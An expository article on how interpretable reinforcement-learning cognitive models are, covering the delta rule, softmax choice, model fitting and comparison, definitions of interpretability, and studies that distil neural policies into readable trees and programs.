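# Interpretability in cognitive models trained with reinforcement learning

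## Cognitive models that learn from reward

A cognitive model is a formal, runnable account of how a person or animal produces behaviour. Many such models describe reinforcement learning, which means learning which actions to take from the rewards that follow them. For example, a rat presses one of two levers, or a person picks one of several slot machines on a screen, and the outcome changes what they do next. A model's interpretability is, roughly, how easily a person can understand what it does and why. Researchers usually consider models made of short equations or labelled parts interpretable, unlike neural networks, whose behaviour depends on many unlabelled learned numbers. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual view that handcrafted models are interpretable but often fit the data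 poorly, while networks can capture complex behaviour but are usually hard to understand. Whether this view holds depends on what the models contain, how researchers train them, and what a reader wants to understand.

### The learning rule and the choice rule

The equations of a cognitive model link what an experimenter can observe, such as past choices and outcomes, to what the person will do next. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) uses the bandit task as its running example. A participant repeatedly chooses between slot machines that pay 1 or 0, each with its own probability of paying 1, and must learn by trial and error which machine pays best.

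The basic model keeps one number per option, its value Q, which estimates the reward the option will bring. After choosing option a and receiving reward r, the model updates that value:

Q(a) becomes Q(a) + α(r − Q(a))

The term in brackets is the reward prediction error, the difference between the actual reward and the expected reward. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that error by which the model corrects its estimate. Psychologists call this the delta rule. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed it in 1972 to explain how animals come to associate a signal with food. *Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture notes by Cohen, Jagadish and colleagues, uses the example of Pavlov's dog. With a learning rate of 0.5 and a reward of 1, the value of the bell rises from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, and the error halves each time. The rule also explains why a light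 acquires no value if it comes on together with a bell that already fully predicts the food, since no prediction error remains.

The prediction error also resembles the activity of dopamine neurons. In recordings from monkeys in the 1990s, these neurons fired when an unexpected reward arrived. Once a monkey had learned that a cue predicted the reward, the neurons fired at the cue, and their activity dropped when the expected reward failed to come. This match is one reason researchers think the terms of the equation may correspond to something in the brain.

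Values alone do not choose. The usual choice rule, the softmax, turns them into probabilities:

P(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(b)), with the sum running over all options b

The inverse temperature β sets how strongly differences in value affect the model's choices. At β = 0 the model chooses at random, and as β grows it picks the higher-valued option more reliably. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.

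A two-trial example illustrates both equations. Options A and B both start at a value of 0.5, with α = 0.3 and β = 3. The person chooses A twice, winning the first time and getting nothing the second.

| Trial | Q(A) before | Q(B) | Probability of A | Choice | Reward | Q(A) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.5 | 0.500 | A | 1 | 0.650 |
| 2 | 0.650 | 0.5 | 0.611 | A | 0 | 0.455 |
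| 3 | 0.455 | 0.5 | 0.466 | | | |

The win raises Q(A) by 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, which gives the model a 0.611 chance of repeating A. The loss then lowers Q(A) by 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195. This change is larger because the loss was more surprising than the win, and the chance of choosing A falls to 0.466, slightly below even. The parameters α and β can partly compensate for each other. After the first win, α = 1 with β = 3 gives the same probability of choosing A as α = 0.3 with β = 10, which is 0.818.

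Researchers interpret such parameters psychologically. Cohen and colleagues describe a study in which people aged 8 to 30 chose between two boxes. The correct box paid out 70% of the time, the other never, and the boxes swapped roles without warning. Participants aged about 13 to 15 did best. When the researchers fitted a model with separate learning rates for rewarded and unrewarded choices, adolescents had the lowest rate for unrewarded ones. The proposed explanation is that a single empty box, which often doesn't mean the boxes have swapped, influenced adolescents less than it influenced children or adults. People hope interpretable models will provide explanations of this kind, which are only as good as the assumption that a fitted parameter measures the process it is named after.

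### Three senses of "trained with reinforcement learning"

Collins (2024) points out in the encyclopedia entry *Reinforcement Learning* that the term can refer to the way animals learn to choose, to a class of problems and algorithms for artificial agents, or to a circuit in the brain. The phrase "trained with reinforcement learning" is also ambiguous, because it covers three procedures that have little in common.

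Cognitive modellers usually use "reinforcement learning model" to mean a model that learns during the task. On each trial, the delta rule uses the reward to update the model's values, while α and β stay fixed for the whole session. The researcher chooses α and β afterwards so that the model's choice probabilities match a particular person's choices. This procedure doesn't optimize the model to earn reward, so the best-fitting model of a person who learns badly also learns badly.

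In machine learning, learning from reward means that an agent practises a task until it earns a lot of reward, and some researchers then compare the trained agent with people. Flimm, Tuzsus and colleagues (2025) did this in *Recurrent Neural Network Exploration Strategies During Reinforcement Learning Depend on Network Capacity*, using recurrent neural networks, which carry an internal state from one trial to the next. Each network played 50,000 episodes of a four-armed bandit with drifting payoffs, at 300 trials per episode, while a standard algorithm (advantage actor-critic) adjusted its weights towards higher reward. The training used no human choices. The researchers then froze the weights and tested the networks on payoff sequences that 31 people had also faced. The networks scored in the human range, and there was no conclusive difference in score between people and the largest networks.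 But the networks chose differently from people, who switched options on 29% of trials on average, while even the group of networks that switched most did so on only 15.3%.

Such a network still learns after its weights are frozen, because its internal state tracks each choice and reward and changes its behaviour within an episode. It therefore has two learning processes, a slow one that shaped the weights during training and a fast one that the trained weights implement.

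*Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent procedure that rewards a language model for predicting people's choices. The reward is one minus the error in the model's forecast of the share of people who chose a gamble, so a forecast of 60% earns 0.89 when the true share was 71%.

Researchers fitted some of the networks that appear beside cognitive models in the literature directly to recorded choices, rather than training them to earn reward. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) distinguish the common practice of training a network to perform a task well from their own method, which trains it to predict what an individual animal or person did. Eckstein and colleagues also state that they did not train their networks to find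 the policy that earns the most reward. Engineers call their approach system identification, and machine-learning researchers call it behavioural cloning. These networks still receive rewards, but only as inputs, as part of the history they use to predict the next choice.

What one can learn by inspecting a network's weights depends on whether it was trained on reward or fitted to human choices. Flimm and colleagues and Eckstein and colleagues both studied recurrent networks on four-armed bandits with drifting payoffs. The weights of a reward-trained network encode a strategy that earns reward, and its resemblance to human behaviour is a finding. A network fitted to choices encodes regularities of human behaviour because it was trained to do so, so only its success in predicting new data counts as evidence.

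In their survey *A neural network walks into a lab*, Ma and Peters (2020) contrasted cognitive process models, which have one to ten parameters fitted to human data, with deep networks, which have a thousand to a billion parameters optimised for a task. They allowed for a further stage in which researchers fit parts of a network to behaviour. The contrast has since become less clear, because the smallest networks of Ji-An and colleagues have 40 to 80 parameters, all fitted to behaviour.

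### Symbolic, modular and deep models

A symbolic model consists of explicit rules, equations or program code over named variables, such as the delta rule with a softmax. Wilson and Collins use a smaller one for teaching, called noisy win-stay-lose-shift. With probability ε, the model chooses at random; otherwise, it repeats its last choice if that choice was rewarded and switches if it was not. With two options and ε = 0.1, it repeats a rewarded choice with probability 0.95, because half of its random choices land on the same option. Its only parameter is ε, and it uses information only from the previous trial.

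A modular model has separate parts, each with one job, that exchange defined signals. The best handcrafted model that Eckstein and colleagues found for their data has a reward module, which updates values much as the delta rule does, and an action module, which receives only the last choice as input and captures any tendency to repeat or avoid it. The model adds the two outputs and then chooses. After the two trials above, A stands at 0.455 and B at 0.5. If an action module adds 0.1 to A, the option just chosen, A's total rises to 0.555 and the probability of choosing it rises from 0.466 to 0.541. The model is now more likely to choose A even though the reward module gives B the higher value, and because the modules are separate, we can trace this preference to the action module.

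Modularity specifies only how the modules are connected. In a further version, Eckstein and colleagues kept both modules but replaced the equations inside them with neural networks. The reward module still receives only the last reward and the old value of the chosen option, so a reader knows what information it can use but no longer knows the formula it applies.

In a deep network, training determines both the formulas and how the computation is divided among the network's parts. The networks used to study reward learning vary widely in size. Those of Flimm and colleagues have 48 to 576 hidden units, while some of those fitted by Ji-An and colleagues have only two. In a two-unit network, the last choice and its outcome update two numbers, which determine the next choice probabilities. The delta-rule model for two options also carries two numbers forward, Q(A) and Q(B). Ji-An and colleagues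 distinguish dynamical variables, which change from trial to trial, from parameters, which stay fixed and specify how the variables change. The two models are equally complex when measured by the number of dynamical variables, but the network has far more parameters, and its two variables have no meaning assigned in advance.

### Fitting and comparing models

All these models produce a probability for every choice, and this allows researchers to score them on one scale. The likelihood of a model is the probability it assigns to the whole sequence of choices a person made. Suppose the person in the example chose B on the third trial. The model gave the three choices probabilities of 0.5, 0.611 and 0.534, and their product is 0.163. Coin-flipping would have given 0.125. Since products of hundreds of such numbers become too small for a computer to handle, researchers add up the logarithms instead:

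LL = Σ ln P(choice on trial t, given everything before it)

LL is −1.81 for the three choices, compared with −2.08 for the coin. Fitting means searching for the parameter values that maximize LL. The search can get stuck on a peak that is not the highest, so Wilson and Collins advise running it from many starting points and keeping the best result.

A high likelihood on the data used for fitting is weak evidence for a model, because flexible models can memorise. Wilson and Collins give the extreme case of a model with one parameter per choice, each set to the choice the person made, which fits perfectly but cannot predict new choices. The most direct remedy is to measure held-out fit, which is how well a model predicts choices that were not used to fit it. Eckstein and colleagues fitted their models to 690 participants, used 86 others to settle design choices such as network size, and scored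 the models on a further 86. Ji-An and colleagues, for their animal data, instead split each subject's trials into ten blocks and scored the model on blocks left out of fitting. These designs test different things, since a model may predict the held-out choices of a known animal well and still predict those of a new animal poorly.

Where data are too scarce to set some aside, researchers often penalise parameters instead. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is the usual formula:

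BIC = k ln(T) − 2 LL

Here k is the number of free parameters, T is the number of choices, and LL is the log-likelihood at the best-fitting values. (Wilson and Collins print an extra logarithm before the last term, although their LL is already a log-likelihood.) Modellers choose the model with the lowest BIC. Over 1,000 trials, each parameter adds ln(1000), or about 6.9 points, to the BIC, so adding a two-parameter tendency to repeat choices is justified only if it raises LL by more than 6.9. Ji-An and colleagues consider this kind of penalty unsuitable for comparing networks with cognitive models, because their parameter counts differ so widely, and use held-out data instead.

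Either score ranks only the models included in the comparison, and the winner can still fail to reproduce important features of the behaviour. Wilson and Collins describe a simulation by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues in which an artificial learner had to detect when the good and bad options switched. A model that only repeats past choices fitted the learner's data better than win-stay-lose-shift did, because the learner often repeated its choices. But the repeating model ignores reward, and when the researchers simulated it on the task, it never reversed its choices. Wilson and Collins conclude that modellers should always simulate the winning model and check that it reproduces the main patterns in the data.

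### The policy, the learning rule and the mind

People who ask for a transparent model may want to understand the policy, the learning rule that produced it, or the mind under study. A model can make one of these easy to understand without clarifying the others.

The policy is the easiest part of the model to identify. In the worked example, the policy is that the model now chooses A with probability 0.466. The learning rule explains how the model arrived at that probability. Cohen and colleagues call this type of model "transparent" because its variables and update steps are explicit, so the term covers both the policy and the learning rule.

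Anyone can study the algorithm that trained the networks of Flimm and colleagues, but it does not reveal what strategy the 576 units learned. To identify the strategy, the researchers fitted cognitive models to the networks' choices, as they would for human participants. Networks fitted to behaviour pose a further difficulty, because the learning rule of interest, which turns a reward into a changed preference, is encoded in the weights. Eckstein and colleagues recovered this rule for one module by feeding in many combinations of reward and old value and plotting the outputs.

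A modeller can write a legible learning rule that fits the data well and still be wrong about how people learn. In her encyclopedia entry, Collins warns that flexible reinforcement-learning algorithms can fit behaviour produced by other processes, such as working memory, so that researchers mistake those processes for reinforcement learning. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, reanalysed seven datasets with 594 participants and found that a fast process based on working memory, together with a slower habit-like one, explained their learning best. Neither component works like a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Her result applies to one family of tasks, in which people learn which response goes with which stimulus and a modeller can separate memory from other processes. Such tasks have long been among the standard evidence for the delta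 rule in people.

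## Definitions of interpretability and the case for symbolic models

A psychologist who calls the delta rule interpretable may mean that a reader can work out its predictions by hand, that its parameters stand for something, or that it correctly describes how a person learns. Machine-learning researchers wrote most of the formal definitions of interpretability, which concern how well a reader understands the model. The standards for judging whether a model correctly describes a person come from cognitive science and the philosophy of explanation. The usual case for symbolic and modular models draws on both kinds of standard, which are easy to confuse.

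### Transparency and explanation after the fact

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) criticizes papers that call their models interpretable without defining the term, which it says is common. It distinguishes transparency, or understanding how a model works, from explanation after the fact, which extracts information from a trained model without necessarily revealing how it works. It considers the transparency of the whole model, its components and its training algorithm.

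A model is simulatable if a person can take its inputs and parameters and work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. Lipton noted that a model's size does not determine how long its calculation is. A decision tree may have thousands of branches, but each prediction follows a single path through them. In a model that learns from reward, even a short equation can require a long calculation. The delta rule fits on one line, but its prediction for trial 200 depends on the 199 trials before it. Lipton concluded that no class of model is inherently interpretable, since an unwieldy list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact network.

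Decomposability requires an intuitive explanation for each input, parameter and calculation. Lipton warned that such explanations can be fragile. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. The fitted value of a learning rate can likewise depend on whether the model includes a tendency to repeat choices.

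Algorithmic transparency concerns how a model is trained. For linear models, training provably converges to a unique solution, but deep networks have no such guarantee. Symbolic cognitive models are not necessarily transparent in this sense either, because the search for their parameters can get stuck in a local optimum.

A model can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a formula with three unexplained constants may be easy to calculate by hand, but its parts have no meaning. Later writers have used the terms differently. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats every simulatable model as also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) keeps Lipton's three names but applies algorithmic transparency to the path from input to output, whereas Lipton applied it to training. Lipton focused mainly on supervised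 learning, in which a model learns from correct answers, and set reinforcement learning aside. For a model that learns during the task, a definition of interpretability must also specify whether the reader should be able to follow the policy or the learning rule.

Explanations after the fact include verbal accounts, pictures of what a network has learned, and lists of similar cases. In one of Lipton's examples, Samantha Krening and colleagues trained an agent on reward and trained a second model on human players' explanations to turn the agent's state into a verbal account of its strategy. Such an account can sound plausible and still lack faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what actually produced the output. Lipton thought that people are interpretable only in this after-the-fact sense, since they may decide by one process and explain by another. If so, a modeller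 can't rely on asking participants how they chose and has to infer the process from their choices.

### Models built to be readable

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that researchers should build models that need no separate explanation, which avoids the problem of whether an explanation is faithful to the model. An explanation that matched a black box completely would equal the original model and could replace it. Any other explanation is wrong somewhere, and even one that reproduces the predictions may misstate the computation. For example, a black box might predict re-arrest from age and criminal record. Both correlate with race in the data Rudin describes, so an explanatory model that uses race could predict the black box's outputs fairly well, and a judge who read it would wrongly conclude that the black box uses race.

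Rudin's alternative is to constrain the model's form so that it is useful to someone or respects what people know about the domain, for instance that an output should always rise when a certain input does. She thinks an all-purpose definition is impossible because the useful constraints differ between domains. Handcrafted cognitive models fit Rudin's description well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests that most applied Bayesian statistics might also qualify, because its models follow an interpretable account of how the data arose.

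One of her methods writes the price of complexity into the training objective:

minimize (share of training cases the model gets wrong) + λ × (size of the model)

If size is the number of rules and λ is 0.01, the model gains another rule only if that rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. The CORELS algorithm solved a problem of this kind and produced three if-then rules based on age, sex and previous offences. On data from a Florida county, the rules predicted re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial score with more than 130 factors. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. In a project on electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms her team tried differed in performance by at most 1%, but interpreting the results helped the team correct the data and improve its predictions.

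This evidence concerns data with meaningful features, such as age or number of offences. A record of choices and rewards does not come with such features, and cognitive modellers spend much of their time deciding which aspects of the history matter. Rudin also specifies that "explanation" in this literature means an understanding of how a model works, as opposed to how the world works. A defendant who wants to challenge a risk score needs to understand the model, whereas a psychologist fits a learning model to understand the person.

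### Testing the reader's understanding

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present something to a human in understandable terms. They objected that researchers assumed they would know interpretability when they saw it, and proposed three ways to evaluate it.

Application-grounded evaluation tests interpretability with real users doing the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. The users of a cognitive model are researchers, so the equivalent test would be whether the model helps them find errors or new facts about learning.

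Human-grounded evaluation gives people a simplified task. In forward simulation, they see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they identify what change would lead to a different output. In the two-trial example from the previous section, a participant might infer that the model would have favoured A on trial 3 if the second choice had been rewarded, because Q(A) would have been 0.755.

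Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formal proxy for interpretability, such as the number of rules, instead of experiments with people. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once such experiments have validated the proxy. However, *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes that there is no set protocol even for measuring simulatability with people.

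In forward simulation, an answer is correct if it matches the model's output, so a participant could get a perfect score on a model whose outputs are all wrong. Doshi-Velez and Kim list scientific understanding among the reasons to want interpretability, and they mention that a feasible explanation may not match the causal structure. Of their three evaluations, only the one that uses a real task could reveal such a mismatch, and only if the task included checking the model against new observations.

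### What an explanation of behaviour requires

Cognitive scientists often start from the three levels of analysis that Marr (1982) set out in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book on vision. His example is a cash register. The computational level covers what the register does and why. It adds because addition is the operation that fits our rules for combining prices. Under those rules, the order of the goods shouldn't affect the bill, and buying nothing should cost nothing. The level of representation and algorithm covers how the register adds, for example by writing numbers in decimal form, adding the last digits first and carrying. The level of implementation covers the physical parts. A child with a pencil may use the same algorithm as the register, with very different hardware.

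For a bandit task, the goal at the computational level might be to earn as much as possible from machines with unknown payoffs. The delta rule with a softmax is one algorithm for this, and dopamine neurons may be part of the implementation. Marr stressed that the levels constrain one another only loosely, so a single computation usually allows several algorithms. For example, he and Tomaso Poggio published an algorithm for matching the images from the two eyes, but evidence, mainly from experiments on perception, later persuaded them that the brain doesn't use it. Their second algorithm fitted the evidence better and rested on the same computational theory. Experiments can distinguish such algorithms because they tend to fail in different ways when they lack information or reach their limits.

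Philosophers of science draw a related distinction between a mechanism that could produce some behaviour and the mechanism that does. Craver (2006), in *When mechanistic models explain*, calls models of these "how-possibly" and "how-actually" models. Two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can be used to multiply numbers, but most people don't multiply that way. Craver and Marr both mention a tic-tac-toe machine that never loses, built from Tinkertoys, a children's building set. Its workings are visible, but they don't explain how people play. Craver argues that a good explanation is also more useful, because it lets us predict how the system would behave if conditions changed, including when its usual regularities would break down.

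*Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation* argues that some models of capacities such as object recognition can meet the standards for explanation without describing a mechanism. It still assesses models partly by whether they describe how a capacity actually works or only how it could work. A cognitive modeller therefore doesn't have to find a neuron for each variable, but still has to show that the person uses the proposed process.

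### A readable learner that is false of the person

A hypothetical example shows how a model can be easy to read, match a learning curve exactly and still be wrong. A person has to learn which of four keys goes with each of many pictures. Each correct press earns a point, and the screen shows the right key after every response.

A researcher describes the person with a two-parameter learner. For every picture, the probability p of a correct response starts at 0.25 and rises after each presentation:

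p becomes p + 0.3(1 − p)

This has the form of the delta rule, with a learning rate of 0.3 and a target of 1. Anyone can calculate it by hand, and both numbers are easy to interpret. The person starts by guessing and closes 30% of the remaining gap each time.

The person learns the correct key for each picture all at once, with a 0.3 chance of doing so after each presentation. They guess among the four keys until they learn it, and then always answer correctly.

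| | Gradual learner | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on presentation 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Correct on presentation 2 | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| Correct on presentation 3 | 0.633 | 0.633 |
| Correct on presentation 4 | 0.743 | 0.743 |
| Correct on presentation 4, after an error on 3 | 0.743 | 0.475 |
| Correct on presentation 4, after a correct response on 3 | 0.743 | 0.898 |

The average curves are identical on every presentation, however long the experiment continues, so the researcher can see the difference only by following individual pictures. An error on presentation 3 means the person hadn't yet learned that picture, so the chance of success on the next one is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.25, or 0.475, whereas the gradual learner has the same chance on every picture.

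Even the fitted value of 0.3 is correct in a sense, but it is the probability of learning a picture all at once, not the amount by which knowledge of a picture improves. The true model is also as short and easy to follow as the false one, so readability is no reason to prefer either.

Similar errors occur with real data. For example, Collins found that memory and habit explain some learning better than standard reinforcement learning does. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* describes another case, in a task where people chose among four options for between 1 and 100 points. The researchers read an automatically written program and thought it updated the chosen option's value with a gradual, error-driven rule. After automatically removing parts of the program, they found that it could do the same job by replacing the old value with the latest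 reward, as a simple memory would.

### Four premises behind the case for symbolic models

The argument for symbolic and modular models starts from equations that people can read and ends with an understanding of how someone learns. It needs four premises:

1. A person can follow the model's computation.
2. The parts of the model mean what their labels say.
3. Behaviour determines which parts are there and what values they take.
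4. The mechanism accounts for the predictable behaviour.

Forward simulation directly tests whether people can follow the computation. The premise would fail if readers given the equations couldn't predict the model's next choice, or did no better than readers given a small network instead. Ma and Peters describe cognitive process models as assemblies of simple, interpretable components, but a reader who understands each component may still lose track of how the components interact over a hundred trials.

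A module's label is misleading if the module doesn't respond to experimental changes as the label implies. For example, the contribution of a "memory" module should weaken when participants have to remember more items. If it doesn't, or if a supposed habit module weakens instead, the labels are wrong. If adding another module greatly changes the fitted learning rate, that would also suggest that the original estimate partly measured something else. A module's name can give an illusion of understanding. Craver warns that "filler terms" such as "encode" and "process" do this when people forget that they stand for an unknown activity, though they are harmless as placeholders.

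The premise that behaviour determines the model would fail if two models with different parts gave the same probability to every choice in the experiment. Researchers can also test it with parameter recovery, in which they simulate choices from a model with known parameter values and then fit the same model to those choices. The premise would fail if the fit didn't return the original values. Whether it holds depends on the task and on how researchers summarise the data. In the picture example, researchers could distinguish gradual from sudden learning by the order of errors but not by average accuracy.

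Finally, a model might be readable, correctly labelled and well determined by the data, and still leave out much of what people do. People's choices vary even when the situation stays the same, which puts a ceiling on the likelihood any model can reach. This ceiling is hard to calculate directly, so Ma and Peters suggest estimating it with a deep network fitted to a large set of human choices. If the network predicts held-out choices clearly better than the symbolic model, the symbolic model has missed a regularity, which refutes the fourth premise for that task. A tie is weaker evidence for the premise, because the network may have had too little data to approach the ceiling.

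### Trading fit against readability

Ma and Peters argue that when a network fits only slightly better than a cognitive model, the cognitive model's greater interpretability may outweigh the difference. A researcher who studies the brain might instead accept a network that behaves less like people because it is easier to relate to neural recordings. The right balance depends on one's "personal utility function for models". Ma and Peters consider this function hard to quantify but think researchers should state and discuss it.

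Rudin's λ is a small example of such a statement because it specifies how much accuracy the modeller will give up to make the model one term shorter. She would add that researchers should first try to build an accurate interpretable model, because this may not require giving up any accuracy. The two positions are compatible if the size of the trade-off differs between tasks and has to be determined empirically.

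The idea of a trade-off fits the first and fourth premises best, because ease of reading and quality of prediction both come in degrees. It is less useful when a label is false. In the picture example, choosing the gradual learner over the true model gains no readability and gets the learning process wrong. Whether that error matters depends on how the model is used. A teacher who wants to know how many presentations will bring pupils above 80% correct can use either model, since both predict five. But a teacher deciding which pictures to practise next needs to know that the ones a pupil has just missed are still unlearned, and the gradual learner does not distinguish them from the rest.

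## Whether a person can follow the computation

The case for symbolic models starts from the premise that a person can follow what they compute. Most research on this premise comes from machine learning, where researchers replace a trained network with a decision tree, a few linear equations or a short program and call the result interpretable. These replacements are fixed policies, unlike cognitive models that learn during the task.

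### One decision and the whole model

Lipton's notion of simulatability covers both working out what a model will do in one particular situation and reading the whole model to learn what it would do in any situation. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) measures these two tasks separately.

A decision tree can contain many more tests than any single decision uses. Each test compares an input with a threshold, and the yes-or-no answer determines which test comes next, until the path ends at an action. The number of tests doubles at each level, so a full tree of depth 10 has 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 tests, but a single decision uses only 10 of them. In contrast, a small network with 2 inputs, 8 hidden units and 3 outputs uses all 2 × 8 + 8 × 3 = 40 of its multiplications for every decision.

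| | Full tree of depth 10 | Network with 2 inputs, 8 hidden units, 3 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| To work out one decision | 10 comparisons | 40 multiplications, plus additions |
| To read the whole model | 1,023 tests and 1,024 end points | 40 weights and 11 added constants |

A person would work out a decision by hand much faster with the tree than with the network. But the network's numbers fit on a few lines, while the tree would fill about 20 pages at 50 tests a page.

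Neither count measures whether the reader sees the strategy. Kohler and colleagues print a linear policy for a standard task called MountainCar, in which a weak engine has to rock a car back and forth to get it out of a valley. The policy calculates three scores from the car's position p and velocity v, and takes the action with the highest score:

- push left: 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575
- do not push: −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.63
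- push right: −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

Near the bottom of the valley, at p = −0.5, a car moving right at v = 0.01 gets scores of −0.218, −0.302 and 0.518, so the policy pushes it right. If the car is moving left at v = −0.03, the scores are 1.015, −1.205 and 0.188, and the policy pushes it left. Each decision takes six multiplications. After working through several cases, a reader may notice that the policy mostly pushes the car the way it is already going, which builds up its swing. Most people would count noticing this pattern as understanding the policy, but a reader could do all the arithmetic correctly without noticing it.

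To follow a prediction from a model that learns, the reader also has to work through the earlier trials. The delta rule takes three steps of arithmetic per trial, so 199 earlier trials add 597 steps to a single prediction. Kohler and colleagues similarly note that a human operator may have to read a policy repeatedly until an episode ends. When they added up computing time over whole episodes, the trade-offs between interpretability and reward stayed the same. But their policies carry nothing over from one step to the next, so this result doesn't show how much harder a learning model would be to follow.

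### How researchers obtain readable policies

Networks learn by making many small adjustments to their weights. Small adjustments don't work for the structure of a tree or program, because adding or removing a test changes the behaviour abruptly. Many researchers therefore train a network first and then train a simpler model to copy its actions, which is called distillation.

The simplest form of distillation is behavioural cloning, here with a network in place of a human subject. Researchers record each situation the network meets as it plays and the action it takes, then fit a tree to the records. The tree will make some mistakes, and these lead to situations that are not in the records. If the tree lets a spacecraft tilt further than the network ever did, it has no examples of how to recover.

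An algorithm called DAgger fixes this by collecting examples where the copy needs them:

1. The expert network plays, and the researchers record the situations it meets and the actions it takes.
2. They fit the student, such as a tree, to these records.
3. The student plays, and they record the situations it reaches.
4. The expert labels each of these situations with the action it would have taken, and the researchers add the labelled situations to the records.
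5. They refit the student to all the records and return to step 3.

A variant called Q-DAgger also weights each situation by how much a mistake there would cost:

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a), with the minimum taken over all actions a

V(s) is the reward the expert can expect from situation s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the reward it can expect if it first takes action a. The weight is V(s) minus the lowest Q(s, a). Suppose the expert expects 200 points. If the worst action would still leave it with 195, the weight is 5, but if the worst action would crash the craft and leave it with −100, the weight is 300. With this weighting, a small tree's few tests are used mainly for situations where the choice of action matters most.

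Kohler and colleagues found that DAgger produced better copies than cloning on both simple control tasks and simulated robots. Copies almost always matched the expert on the simple tasks. On the robots and on Atari video games, the average copy performed worse than the expert even with the best version of DAgger.

Researchers can also search for a readable policy directly, without a network to copy. *Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) does this for job shop scheduling, the problem of ordering jobs on machines so that the last one finishes as early as possible. Its programs choose between five rules of thumb that factories use, such as taking the operation with the shortest processing time first. An outer loop randomly changes the program's structure, and an inner loop tunes the numbers in each changed program by Bayesian optimization, which uses the results so far to decide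 which values to try next. The best program becomes the starting point for the next round. Hu, Zhang and Baier report that the programs produced better schedules than both the fixed rules and methods based on deep networks on eight public sets of problems.

One program they print has two conditions. The first is

1.00 + 0.79·LD − 0.84·AM + 1.20·AO − 0.84·JD − 1.84·ST > 0

where AM, for example, is the share of machines that are free, and the other letters stand for similar summaries of the workshop. If the condition holds, the program favours the job with the most work remaining. Otherwise it checks a second condition of the same form and chooses either the job with the fewest operations remaining or the operation with the shortest processing time. Suppose the five summaries are 0.2, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.6. The first sum comes to −0.138, so the condition fails. The second comes to 0.494, and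 the program picks the job with the fewest operations remaining.

The program fits on five lines and each decision takes at most ten multiplications, so it is easy to follow in both senses that Kohler and colleagues measure. But each condition combines five quantities with different signs, and it's hard to describe in words when the program will favour one rule over another.

### Measuring readability without readers

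Experiments with human readers are expensive, so Kohler and colleagues use measurements that a computer can make. They use the time a policy takes to choose an action as a proxy for the effort of working out one decision, and the policy's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy.

The study distilled expert networks from a public collection into 15 types of policy: linear policies, ordinary trees of five sizes, oblique trees of five sizes and small networks of four sizes. An oblique tree tests a weighted sum of inputs at each step, much as the scheduling program does. The 16 tasks ranged from balancing a pole to playing Atari games. For the Atari games, the policies received a list of the objects on the screen instead of the image. Repeated runs of the distillation methods produced about 40,000 policies, roughly 35,000 of them for the simple control tasks.

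The proxies work only if all the policies are written in comparable code. A program that uses a software library to run a network's multiplications in bulk may need just one line to get the next action, and its running time depends on the library and the hardware. Kohler and colleagues therefore "unfolded" each policy into plain Python that carries out every multiplication and comparison in order, as a person would, and timed all the policies on the same type of processor. Before unfolding, policies of the same type got almost the same score even when some had many times more parameters than others, which contradicts earlier findings that people rate small and large trees differently. After unfolding, the scores reflected the policies' complexity.

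Whether trees or networks scored as more readable depended on the proxy. Trees did better on time per decision because each decision follows only one path through the tree. Networks could do better on size than trees with a similar number of parameters. The size result agrees with Lipton's argument that a compact network can be easier to follow than a very deep tree.

Kohler and colleagues then compared readability with reward and found that no type of policy offered the best trade-off on every task. A small network offered the best trade-off on both proxies for LunarLander, in which a spacecraft must land softly, while a tree did for the video game Pong. More readable policies did not always earn less reward. On LunarLander, policies could become simpler up to a point without losing reward, and on Pong only policies below a certain complexity solved the game. The researchers suggest that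 simplicity can help a policy generalize, as it does in other kinds of statistical model.

How readable a policy could be depended heavily on the number of inputs. Fairly readable policies solved Pong, which has 20 inputs, and a simulated running robot with 17, but none of the distilled policies solved Seaquest, a submarine game with 180. The researchers also trained a statistical model to predict two measures of readability, time per decision and policy size, from the properties of a task. The number of inputs accounted for 81% of the importance for time per decision and 36% for size. Many cognitive models are at the easy end of this range because they have few inputs. In a bandit task, for example, the model receives only a choice and a reward on each trial.

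Kohler and colleagues support the proxies by noting that they lead to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies. They also checked the proxies against formal verification, in which software proves that a policy never takes a certain action in a certain range of situations, for example that a lander close to the ground never pushes itself downwards. Verification took far longer for networks that the proxies scored as less readable. However, the agreement with user studies concerns broad rankings, and the verification check compares one computer measurement with another. Neither shows that the proxies predict how long a person takes with a given policy or how many mistakes they make.

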